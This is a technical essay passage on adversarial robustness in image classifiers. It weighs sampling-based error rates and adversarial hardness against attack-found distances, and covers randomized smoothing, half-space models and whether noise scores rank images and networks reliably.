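
### A gap in level is not a lack of correlation

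All these results compare how many errors noise and attacks find at a given size. A supporter of sampling can accept them and still maintain that hardness tracks attack distance. Suppose an attack finds errors at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three images, and noise reaches PROVERO's threshold at 20, 50 and 90. At ε = 1 the attack succeeds on every image while sampling finds almost nothing, yet the correlation between the two distances is exactly 1 because their ratio is constant. The flat-boundary formula also suggests a constant ratio, since it depends on ε_min and r only through ε_min/r.

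Both findings occur in the same architectures, and neither is evidence against the other. Baluta and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 with the C&W attack for both VGG19 and ResNet50. Sutton and colleagues found almost no noise errors in these architectures at up to five times the attack distance.

The reply shows that the sceptics' main evidence doesn't address ranking, but it doesn't show that sampling works, because a large gap is equally compatible with no correlation. Neither study correlated hardness, or any similar noise distance, with attack-found distances across images.

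Rossolini comes closest to testing this view, with a rank correlation across images between error rates under plain noise and under shifted noise. The correlation is fairly high at the reference κ, then falls quickly as κ increases. Some fall was inevitable, because at high κ nearly every draw on nearly every image causes an error, so the images hardly differ in error rate. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show that noise and attacks expose different images.

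The experiment with 2,000 perturbations offers a better clue. Sutton and colleagues scaled the noise to each image's own attack distance, so if the ratio were constant, all images would start to fail at about the same multiple. On CIFAR-10, between 2% and 3% failed at five times the attack distance, while most had still not failed at ten times, so the ratio differs by more than a factor of two between some images. This variation makes a ranking less accurate but does not necessarily make it useless, because the attack distances also vary a great deal. For aeroplanes and cats, their standard deviation is about three quarters of their mean.

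On ImageNet the test stops too early to reveal the spread. More than 97% of the attackable photographs had not failed at ten times the attack distance, and the flat-boundary formula suggests that many would not fail until nearer a hundred times. If the attack has an L2 size of 1, noise a hundred times larger changes a typical pixel value by about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that strong badly degrades the picture, and the network's mistakes on it may have little to do with the boundary an attacker would cross. This is the sceptics' best remaining argument against using noise to rank images, and it depends on the shape of real decision boundaries.

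The sceptical objection to absolute claims of safety still holds despite the reply. A tester who finds no errors in 700,000 samples at 4/255 can't conclude that an attacker limited to 4/255 would fail, because PGD succeeded at that bound on every photograph Rossolini tried on ResNet-50. Drawing more samples won't help when the share of errors may be 10^−329. Dividing the hardness by a typical ratio doesn't give a reliable safe distance either. Finding the ratio for a network requires attacking it, which gives up the advantage of an attack-independent score. The ratio also varies enough on CIFAR-10 that the result for a single image could still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

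Sampling at one small, fixed ε also can't rank images by how robustly an ordinary ImageNet network classifies them, since almost every image ties at zero errors. Searching for ε_Hard avoids the ties by enlarging the ball until errors appear. The sceptics' wider claim, that random sampling reveals little about what a directed search would find, therefore doesn't follow from the gap alone. Within one network, whether the claim holds depends on how much the ratio of noise distance to attack distance varies from image to image. Comparing two networks also requires the typical ratio to be similar in both, which neither study tested.

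## The view that the two measures serve different purposes

Some researchers measure average-case robustness because they consider random noise a danger in itself, even if an attacker can find errors that such noise almost never causes. They do not intend the measure to predict robustness against attacks.

### Failures without an adversary

In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), Wang, Webb and Rainforth give the example of a self-driving car. Its sensors are imperfect, so the network never receives exactly the scene in front of it, but nobody chooses these distortions to cause harm. Engineers can rarely build a network that no distortion would fool, but they don't need to as long as such a distortion is unlikely enough.

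Their score for a whole network is the probability of a wrong label when both the image and the noise are random:

P( f(X + noise) ≠ Y ),

where Y is the true label of the image X. One noisy copy of each test image is often enough to estimate this, because the sampling errors on individual images cancel out. With 10,000 images and an error rate of 8%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. A PROVERO query can need far more samples for a single image, because it has to settle whether errors around that image are rarer than one in a thousand. The cheaper score leaves that question open, and very rare failures need special estimation methods.

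Wang and colleagues also argue that worst-case testing discards information. At a fixed ε, an image fails the test whether one perturbation in a trillion causes an error or half of them do. They imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on equipment that varies between hospitals and adds random noise. The network might withstand every attack on 80% of the scans but often fail under ordinary noise on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that is right for 95% of noisy scans, even if attacks succeed on many more scans than they do with the first network.

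Their experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the preference, though not quite for the reason in the example. They trained one network on random noise and another on PGD attacks with the same L∞ bound. Under noise at that bound, the noise-trained network labelled 92.4% of test images correctly and the adversarially trained one 88.1%. The adversarially trained network also scored 88.1% on clean images, so noise did not reduce its overall accuracy. It scored lower than the noise-trained network because it was less accurate on ordinary images. Under a PGD attack, the noise-trained network scored 0.2% and the adversarially trained one 40.1%.

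Another argument for this view is that worst-case robustness is hard to learn. The adversarially trained network withstood PGD on 67.3% of its training images but only 40.1% of new ones, while the noise-trained network's accuracy under noise fell only from 98.1% on training images to 92.4% on new ones. This is a good reason to expect more progress on noise, but it doesn't show that worst-case robustness is unnecessary.

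The argument from safety engineering is more direct. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, connects worst-case robustness with security and average-case robustness with safety and reliability. Reliability engineers use failures per unit of time for flight-control software, which runs continuously, and the probability of failure each time the system has to act for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown. Safety standards set the acceptable levels. Engineers can use an error rate under realistic noise to calculate such figures, but they cannot use ε_min, because it measures a distance rather than how often failures occur. Zhao adds that safety belongs to the whole system, including its backups and human supervisors, and that engineers still lack a rigorous method for turning a network's score into a claim about the system.

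This argument depends on choosing the right noise. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested a ResNet-18 that correctly labelled 90.7% of clean images of colorectal tissue. Its average-case robustness was 77.0% under changes in colour saturation, 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. A hospital that had measured only robustness to saturation changes would have badly underestimated its risk from motion blur.

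Wang and colleagues accept that testers will rarely know the exact distribution of noise, and advise them to cover every kind of perturbation that concerns them. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) learns the distribution from data instead of fixing it in advance, which gives a more conservative score. If a tester could pick any distribution within the ε-ball, the most damaging choice would put all its weight on a single adversarial example, and the score would then measure worst-case robustness.

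### Tolerating a small share of errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) take a middle position in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They count an image as robust if at most a share ρ of the perturbations within ε cause an error. Their ρ corresponds to the threshold θ in adversarial hardness, but they fix ε and count the robust images instead of searching for the largest ε.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and they attribute much of this loss to a few rare perturbations. In a simple model with two bell-shaped classes of data, they compare the best possible ordinary error rate with the lowest error rate a linear classifier can reach when it must also be robust. The gap persists for any number of dimensions d if the classifier must resist every perturbation, but shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if it may fail on any fixed share ρ of perturbations above zero.

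The same geometry gives a less favourable explanation of why this robustness is so easy to achieve. For a flat boundary and an L2 ball in 150,528 dimensions, a classifier can satisfy ρ = 1% with a boundary only 0.6% of ε from the image. Tightening ρ to one in a million raises the distance to just 1.2% of ε, so an attacker would still need to move the image very little.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments used uniform noise within an L∞ bound of 8/255 and a PGD attack, and the results show that the two goals can be far apart.

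| Training | Clean images | Random noise | Right on at least 99% of noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

The probabilistically robust network is the best of the three for someone who expects only noise of this kind, but it is useless against a capable attacker.

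Even the comparison under noise depends on which images are counted. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of average-case robustness, includes only images that the network labels correctly before any noise is added. It treats Robey and colleagues' decision to include the other images as an inconsistency. Dividing the fourth column of the table by the second gives a rough estimate of the effect. About 98% of the adversarially trained network's correct images pass the 99% test, against 94% for the probabilistically robust one, so the order reverses. Both ways of counting are defensible. A hospital wants as many correct diagnoses as possible, so it should count every image, while a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of noise should leave out images that the network mislabelled without it.

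In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) give the most extreme adversarial examples less weight, so that training doesn't favour the worst case at the expense of the average.

### Two classifiers in opposite order

Baluta and colleagues gave no numbers for their two classifiers, so the numbers here are added to illustrate the conflict. The input space has only two dimensions and ε is 1, so the ball is a disc. Classifier f1 is right at every point within 0.7 of the image and wrong at every point beyond that. Classifier f2 is wrong only in a narrow wedge that starts 0.3 from the image and covers 5% of all directions.

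| | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest error (ε_min) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial density at ε = 1 | 51% | 4.6% |
| Largest ε with density below 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An attacker who can move the image by 0.5 defeats f2 but not f1. Random noise spread over the whole disc defeats f1 about half the time and f2 about one time in 22. So f1 is the better choice against attackers, and f2 is better against this noise.

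The reversal depends on ε. At ε = 0.6, f1 makes no errors and is better by both measures. The density ranking changes only when ε exceeds about 0.71.

The last row ranks the classifiers in the same order as ε_min, which also matters for the proposal to use hardness as a proxy. Hardness with a small threshold measures where errors begin, not how much of the larger ball they fill. It would favour f2 only if the wedge covered less than 0.1% of the circle, because the error density around f2 would then never reach the threshold. Experiments by Sutton and colleagues showed that errors this sparse are not unusual in high dimensions.

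### Turning noise into a guarantee

Baluta and colleagues drew the two classifiers to explain why density matters to randomised smoothing, a defence that relies on majority votes. If each classifier votes on many noisy copies sampled from the disc, f1 gives the wrong answer, because 51% of its votes are wrong, and f2 gives the right one.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much protection such a vote provides. They start with any network, the base classifier f, and build a smoothed classifier g, whose answer is the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. To certify an image:

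1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the label's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the L2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. This bound is the simpler form, which treats all the other labels as a single label with probability 1 − p. The general form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), uses a separate upper limit p_B on the runner-up label's probability and can give a larger radius.

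Suppose σ is 0.5 and 98,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "goldfish". The lower bound p is then about 0.9786, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.03, and R is about 1.01. With 99.9% confidence, no perturbation with an L2 size below 1.01 can change g's answer. A perturbation of about that size could change 100 pixel values by 25 brightness levels each.

The guarantee works because moving the image by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is small, so the probability of "goldfish" can't collapse. Cohen and colleagues proved that it falls fastest when f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, where it drops to

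Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.8 leaves the original label with a probability of at least 67%. At 1.01, that probability could fall to 50%, and another label could win. The half-space model is the worst arrangement of errors consistent with the vote, so the guarantee holds whatever shape the real boundary has. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius.

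They applied the method to 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 as the base. They had trained the ResNet-50 on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean photographs doesn't necessarily recognise noisy ones. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of the photographs correctly, including 49% that were also certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified only 44% correctly, including 12% that were also certified to a radius of 3.

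An average-case measurement guarantees worst-case behaviour here, but only for g, not for the original network f. For a 224 × 224 colour image and σ = 0.5, the noisy copies lie about 194 away from the image, so a small pocket of errors in f only 0.01 from the image will have almost no effect on the vote. An operator who certifies g but runs f alone to save time has no protection from an attacker who finds that pocket.

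The classifier g labels each image by a vote over noisy copies of it. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, but at σ = 0.25 the vote was too close to decide the label for 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies cut this to 1%.

Baluta and colleagues are right that smoothing gives testers a reason to prefer a base network with a low density of errors, provided they measure density at the distance of the noisy copies that smoothing uses. At σ = 0.25, the noisy copies of a 224 × 224 image are about 97 from the original in the L2 norm, far beyond the tiny perturbations in PROVERO's speed test on ImageNet.

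Smoothing also doesn't improve average-case robustness. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their own networks, it increased resistance to attacks but usually slightly reduced accuracy under noise. Averaging makes the networks' answers more stable, including some that are wrong.

### Systems that anyone can reach

An attacker searches for perturbations that cause errors rather than drawing them at random. If a system accepts images from the public, one adversarial example is enough to defeat it, even if such examples fill a tiny share of the perturbation ball. Baluta and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that an adversary would go for "the weakest link". The objection undermines the argument from acceptable failure rates. The failure rate then depends on how often people attack and how often they succeed, and an error density of one in a trillion is no evidence that either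 is low.

Zhao accordingly claims only that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for models in benign environments. A model that inspects parts in a closed factory might qualify. A self-driving car is a harder case because it faces both sensor noise and deliberate attacks, such as stickers placed on road signs. A good score under noise doesn't show whether the car can withstand those attacks.

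Supporters of average-case testing can reply that an evaluation may report both measures, and several of them already do this. Wang and colleagues describe their score as "not a replacement for adversarial risk". Zhang and colleagues list accuracy under four attacks alongside the noise scores of the 229 models in their benchmark, and find that adversarial training usually improves both.

This reply is convincing, though incomplete. Reporting both measures exposes trade-offs that a single score would hide, but it doesn't settle them. A buyer choosing between the last two networks in the CIFAR-10 table would still have to judge whether protection from attackers is worth losing nine percentage points of clean accuracy, and that depends on who can alter the images.

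Reporting both measures also requires running an attack, usually a white-box one. A tester with only black-box access can still report an error rate for a stated kind of noise. But if the system faces adversaries, the worst-case error rate is still missing, unless it can be predicted from the error rate under noise.

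## How decision-boundary shape links noise errors to attack distances

The error rate under noise can predict how well an attack will work only if the errors that noise causes are related to the error nearest the image. They could be related, for example, if the decision boundary near the image is flat. Its distance from the image then determines both how often noise pushes the image across it and how far an attacker has to move the image to cross it.

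### The half-space model

Suppose the errors around an image fill everything beyond one flat boundary at L2 distance r. The shortest route to an error runs at right angles to the boundary, so ε_min = r. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the movement along the shortest route affects the label, and for Gaussian noise the movement along any fixed direction is itself Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ. The noisy copy is an error if this one random number exceeds r, which happens with probability

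μ = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of t. Solving for the distance gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the image. That distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d, but the distance from the image to its noisy copies does, and is about σ√d. In three dimensions, the noisy copies are about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its noisy copies are about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

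The same formula implies that a classifier with a flat boundary would need an error rate below 10^−15 under noise with σ = 0.6 to keep the nearest error more than 5 away from an image. That rate is far too low to measure by plain sampling.

### From noise to adversarial hardness

PROVERO draws points uniformly from a ball instead of adding Gaussian noise, but in high dimensions this makes little difference. A random point in a ball of radius ε is displaced along any fixed direction by a nearly Gaussian amount with standard deviation ε/√d. Putting ε/√d in place of σ gives the adversarial density:

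density ≈ Φ(−r√d/ε).

Hardness is the ε at which the density reaches θ. For θ = 0.001, Φ⁻¹(θ) is −3.09, so in the L2 norm

ε_Hard ≈ ε_min · √d / 3.09.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388 and the factor is about 126. If an attacker needs to move such an image by 0.3, its hardness should be about 38. A perturbation of this length changes a typical pixel value by only about 0.1. PROVERO's tolerance could raise the factor to as much as 135, because the program may keep returning "Yes" until the density reaches 0.002.

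Every image given to one network has the same d, and so would have the same factor. If all boundaries were flat and both distances were exact, the within-model correlation in L2 would be 1.

In the L∞ norm, which Baluta and colleagues used for PGD, a flat boundary isn't enough to fix the factor. Let w be the vector at right angles to the boundary, so that its entries show how strongly each pixel value pushes the image towards an error. An L∞ attack moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, and its effect is ε times the sum of the sizes of the entries, ‖w‖₁. Uniform noise pushes some values the right way and others the wrong way. Its net effect is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. Setting the density to 0.001 gives

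ε_Hard ≈ ε_min · √3 · (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / 3.09.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved a general result of this kind, with upper and lower bounds, for a family of norms. They also pointed out the extreme case of a classifier that uses only one pixel value. Noise and attacks can then change the classification only through that value, so the two distances are almost equal.

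| Flat boundary, 224 × 224 colour image | ε_Hard / ε_min at θ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| L2, any direction of w | 126 |
| L∞, all values equally important | 218 |
| L∞, w in a random direction | 174 |
| L∞, 1% of values equally important, the rest irrelevant | 22 |
| L∞, one value important | 1 |

If the network relies on many pixels for one photograph and few for another, the L∞ ratio will differ between them even when both boundaries are flat. The half-space model therefore gives more reason to expect a high correlation with C&W in L2 than with PGD in L∞. On the five ImageNet networks, Baluta and colleagues found a slightly higher average correlation with PGD. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the half-space model.

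### Attacks confined to random subspaces

The √d in these formulas is older than the work on hardness. Fawzi and colleagues had derived it for linear classifiers in 2015, with noise drawn from the surface of a sphere. A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested whether deep networks behave in a similar way. They studied a mixture of noise and attack that they call semi-random noise:

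1. Choose m directions at random. Together they span an m-dimensional subspace, a flat slice through the space of images.
2. Search for the shortest perturbation inside the slice that changes the label.
3. Divide its length by that of the shortest perturbation the search can find without the restriction.

If the boundary is flat, a step in the best direction within a random m-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional input space moves only about √(m/d) of its length towards the boundary. An attack restricted to the slice therefore has to go about √(d/m) times as far as an ordinary attack. The two attacks are the same when m = d, and when m = 1 the attacker can choose only how far to go along a random direction.

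The table gives the measured ratio divided by √(d/m), so a flat boundary should give a value close to 1. Each entry is a mean and standard deviation over 1,000 samples. VGG-F is a smaller, faster relative of VGG-19. LeNet is an early convolutional network, which was trained on CIFAR-10 here.

| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
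| VGG-19 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
| LeNet | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |

This is the best evidence that the half-space model describes large classifiers. The averages for the two ImageNet networks are within 4% of the prediction. The spread matters even more for ranking images, and at m = d/100 on VGG-19, the ratio varies by only about 8% of its mean. If attack distances vary by half their mean, an independent 8% variation in the ratio would leave a correlation of about 0.99 between the restricted and unrestricted distances.

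However, the table doesn't cover the conditions under which PROVERO works. For a 224 × 224 image, an attacker restricted to a hundredth of the dimensions can still combine about 1,500 directions, and the search succeeds at around ten times the unrestricted distance. Measuring hardness involves no search within a slice, and on a flat boundary hardness is about 126 times ε_min. Fawzi and colleagues also used a similar search for both distances, so if the search overshot by 20% on an image in both cases, the overshoot would cancel out of the ratio.

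The table also leaves out single random directions, which the theory covers only loosely. With one flat boundary between two classes, its 90% range for the distance along a random line runs from 0.31 to 33 times √d · ε_min. Much of that width is unavoidable, because a line almost parallel to the boundary travels very far before reaching it. Hardness varies less because it depends on the share of errors over many random points rather than on a single direction.

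### Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested the formula with actual noise. For each image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error in L2. They did this for several CIFAR-10 networks and for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, including versions trained differently. Most of the points fell close to the line r = 2.33σ. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the error rate in noise.

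The plot is less informative about individual images, because each point shows the medians of a group of 50. Medians hide most of the scatter within a group, and scatter lowers a within-model correlation. Bars from the 25th to the 75th percentile show some of that scatter, but Ford and colleagues give no correlation coefficient across images. They also ran PGD only up to a distance of 1, so the plot cannot show how well the formula works for images whose nearest error is further away.

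They do examine a few images individually. For one CIFAR-10 image, the model mislabelled about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.106 away, and PGD found one at 0.12. A typical noisy copy was about 2.8 from the original, but the average of many mislabelled copies was only 0.33 away and was still mislabelled. Averaging cancels the random movement parallel to the boundary and keeps the movement towards it. If the errors had been scattered in unrelated pockets, their average would probably have been labelled correctly.

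The formula fits another CIFAR-10 image less well. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159, while the published prediction is 0.081. That prediction corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, but the paper prints 0.21%, which would give 0.115. The error PGD found is farther away than either prediction, but the attack was targeted, and one aimed at any wrong label might have found a closer error.

For a photograph of a panda, the half-space model's prediction was off by much more, and in the other direction. At σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From this rate, the model predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one reasonably close to that, at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found an error labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

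The panda is a weaker counterexample than it appears, because the 0.1% includes only noisy copies labelled as poodles. If the indri boundary were flat, it alone would cause errors in about 38% of noisy copies at this σ. Ford and colleagues don't report the total error rate for the panda. If it was near 38%, a tester who counted every wrong label would have predicted the distance correctly. If it was near 0.1%, the indri region must be so narrow that noise almost never hits it, and any score based on sampling would greatly overestimate this image's robustness.

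### Uniform noise on VGG-19

Franceschi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to adversarial hardness. They sampled uniformly from balls in several norms and searched for the radius at which 1.5% of the points caused errors. This radius is the same kind of quantity as ε_Hard, but with an error threshold 15 times higher. They compared it with the distance found by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the nearby boundaries as flat and steps to the closest one. For VGG-19, they used 200 ImageNet photographs for each norm and reported that their formula predicted the noise radius accurately.

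The formula has one free constant, 0.72, which was fitted on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and carried over to VGG-19 unchanged. It's encouraging that the same constant worked for such a different network. Still, "accurately" has to allow for some error in the formula itself, which in L2 puts the noise radius at 198 times the attack distance, whereas the exact calculation for a flat boundary gives 179. The comparison also concerns only the overall level at each norm, so it doesn't show whether photographs with a larger noise radius also needed larger changes from DeepFool.

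In another experiment, Franceschi and colleagues compared individual photographs. Rounding pixel values to a coarser scale, as image compression does, adds an error that behaves much like uniform L∞ noise, so the half-space model can predict how coarsely one can round an image before VGG-19 changes its label. If an L∞ attack can change the label by shifting pixel values by a tenth of a brightness level, the formula allows rounding steps of about 32 levels. That leaves eight shades per colour, or 3 bits instead of the usual 8. For each of 8,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the fewest bits that kept the label unchanged and plotted that number against the photograph's attack distance. They judged the prediction a good approximation.

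This plot covers far more photographs than the 25 per network that Baluta and colleagues used, and it links a noise-like tolerance to an attack distance within one large network. But the evidence is coarse. Each extra bit halves the rounding steps, so images whose distances differ by less than a factor of two often need the same number of bits. Franceschi and colleagues also don't give a correlation coefficient.

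Franceschi and colleagues also tested noise that affects only the brightest pixels, on 30,000 photographs. If the direction of the boundary is unrelated to which pixels are bright, the ratio of noise distance to attack distance should stay near √d however few pixels receive the noise. The ratio mostly stayed within the factor of two they allowed either way, but it rose above that range for photographs with large white areas. They suspect that white pixels often belong to the background and so are not randomly placed with respect to the boundary. A score based on this noise would make such photographs look more robust than they are.

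### A guarantee about noisy images

So far, every prediction has assumed something about the boundary's shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality assumes nothing about it. Take any set of errors, however strange, and suppose that Gaussian noise around an image lands in it with probability μ, below one half. The inequality implies that

median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

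The right-hand side is the same expression as in the half-space model, and the two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space. For a given error rate, no arrangement of errors keeps the noisy copies further from them than a half-space does. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

Ford and colleagues compared this limit with five trained networks. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and took the median distance. The medians were close to the limit, but PGD can overestimate these distances, so the true medians may be somewhat lower.

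When a classifier makes errors on noisy copies of an image, the inequality guarantees adversarial examples near the noisy copies, but not near the clean image, which is far from them. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that sphere. A typical copy is 5.54 from the clean image and only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the half-space model predicts.

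The inequality also allows the opposite failure, a thin spike of errors close to the clean image. Predicting the attack distance from noise errors therefore still depends on the shape of the boundary.

### Why the ratio varies between images

The PROVERO correlations are well below 1, with a coefficient of 0.73 for VGG19 and C&W. If the ratio of hardness to attack distance varied independently of the distance, a correlation that low would require the ratio to vary nearly as much as the distances do on a logarithmic scale. Even at 0.88, the top of the 95% interval, the ratio would have to vary about half as much as the distances. This is hard to reconcile with the 8% spread that Fawzi and colleagues found on the same architecture, so the extra variation must come either from the difference between their restricted attacks and PROVERO's random points or from the measurements.

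One candidate explanation is the number of nearby classes. An ImageNet network has 999 wrong labels for every photograph, and noise can push the image into any of them, while ε_min depends only on the closest. Suppose ten flat boundaries lie at the same distance and at right angles to one another. Each then contributes only a tenth of the permitted density, and the factor falls from 126 to 104. With a hundred such boundaries, it falls to 91. Images with many nearby classes therefore have a somewhat lower hardness than their attack distance would suggest, but this effect alone is too small to explain a coefficient of 0.73.

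Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) derived the exact formula for several flat boundaries at any angle in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. The formula replaces Φ with its multivariate version, with one dimension per wrong label, to avoid counting a noisy copy twice when it crosses two boundaries. In the networks they examined, the boundaries were far from perpendicular. When boundaries face in similar directions, the errors beyond them overlap, so extra classes lower the factor by less than in the example above.

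Curvature can do more to weaken the link between noise errors and attack distances. With a flat boundary, a random point at the hardness radius is about 126 times ε_min from the image, and nearly all of that displacement is parallel to the boundary. At a parallel distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R has bent away from its flat approximation by about t²/(2R). If the boundary bends equally in every direction, a radius of curvature of 79,000 times ε_min is enough to change its effective distance by 10%. Bending towards the image makes errors more common and lowers the hardness, while bending away raises it.

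A bend in the decision boundary along just one direction hardly affects the noise error rate, because the noise moves the image only about a third of ε_min in any single direction. The error rate depends on the total bend over all 150,000 or so directions, and bends towards the image cancel bends away from it.

We can't tell from the published pictures how large this total is. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of three classifiers' boundaries and found them nearly flat, apart from sharp corners where regions of different classes meet. The curvature they estimated from these slices was low enough for their theory to hold for subspaces with a thousandth of the full number of dimensions. That requires a radius of curvature several thousand times ε_min, and a boundary with that radius looks straight on a plot. Yet a boundary that bent the same way in every direction with a radius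 of 7,000 times ε_min would shift by more than ε_min at the hardness radius. Hardness therefore depends heavily on whether the bends in different directions add up or mostly cancel, and a two-dimensional slice shows bending in only one direction.

Han and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this question by estimating average-case robustness in two ways that don't require counting errors. One method uses the network's outputs and gradients at the image and treats every boundary as flat. The other first averages them over a few noisy copies of the image, which allows for bending that is the same in all directions. They compared both estimates with the result of 10,000 random samples per image, using small images and networks such as ResNet18.

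Both estimates were accurate when the noise was weak and less accurate as it grew. The averaged estimate was more accurate, but the simple one was nearly as good on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18. This suggests that, for weak noise around small images, the boundary that noise meets is close to the one a gradient attack would aim for. Both estimates also worked over a wider range of noise on networks trained to have smaller gradients. Han and colleagues didn't test ImageNet networks or measure attack distances, so their results support the mechanism but don't show how strong the correlation should be.

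The flat approximation is also much faster to compute. For 50 CIFAR-10 images, sampling took about 20 minutes on a GPU, while the averaged estimate took six seconds and the simple one took two. But both shortcuts need gradients, and therefore white-box access.

Safety engineers have used the same approximation to estimate how often a system will fail. *Form Sorm*, a software manual page from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), calls it the first-order reliability method. Engineers find the most probable point of failure and replace the boundary there with a flat one. Under Gaussian noise that is equal in every direction, that point is the nearest adversarial example. A second-order version accounts for the boundary's curvature. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) compared both versions with their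 own method, which uses attacks to decide where to sample. Their method gave accurate failure rates on digits and CIFAR-10, but they acknowledge that it can't handle images as large as ImageNet's.

Limited evidence suggests that gradients also lead to noise errors on ImageNet. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, estimated the failure rate of a ResNet18 on one photograph under uniform noise of at most 0.01 per pixel value. An existing rare-event method that didn't use gradients estimated a rate of zero, even with large samples, while methods that followed the gradient found failures. The noise errors were therefore at least partly in the direction an attacker would search, though one photograph is little evidence of how often this happens.

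Measurement error could account for much of the remaining shortfall. Baluta and colleagues gave C&W a fixed number of iterations, so it may have overshot by different amounts on different images. The half-space model can help check this because it predicts the ratio of hardness to C&W distance as well as their correlation. On VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with 224 × 224 images, the ratio should be near 126, or a little lower where many classes are close. Overshooting would lower the ratio, and rerunning the attack with more iterations would raise it again. If the ratio still varied widely between images under the strongest available attack, curved boundaries would be the more likely cause.

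## Whether the estimates rank models as well as images

Baluta and colleagues recommend hardness for comparing networks, although all their correlations are within single models. An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Two models classify the same three images:

| | A: attack-found distance | A: hardness | B: attack-found distance | B: hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.1 | 30 |
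| Image 2 | 0.4 | 50 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Image 3 | 0.6 | 75 | 0.3 | 90 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 50 | 0.2 | 60 |

Within each model, hardness is exactly proportional to attack distance, so both within-model correlations are 1. But B has higher hardness than the other model on every image, even though an attacker can defeat it with perturbations half the size. A tester who relied on hardness would choose the weaker model. Pooling the images wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the correlation across all six pairs is still 0.57.

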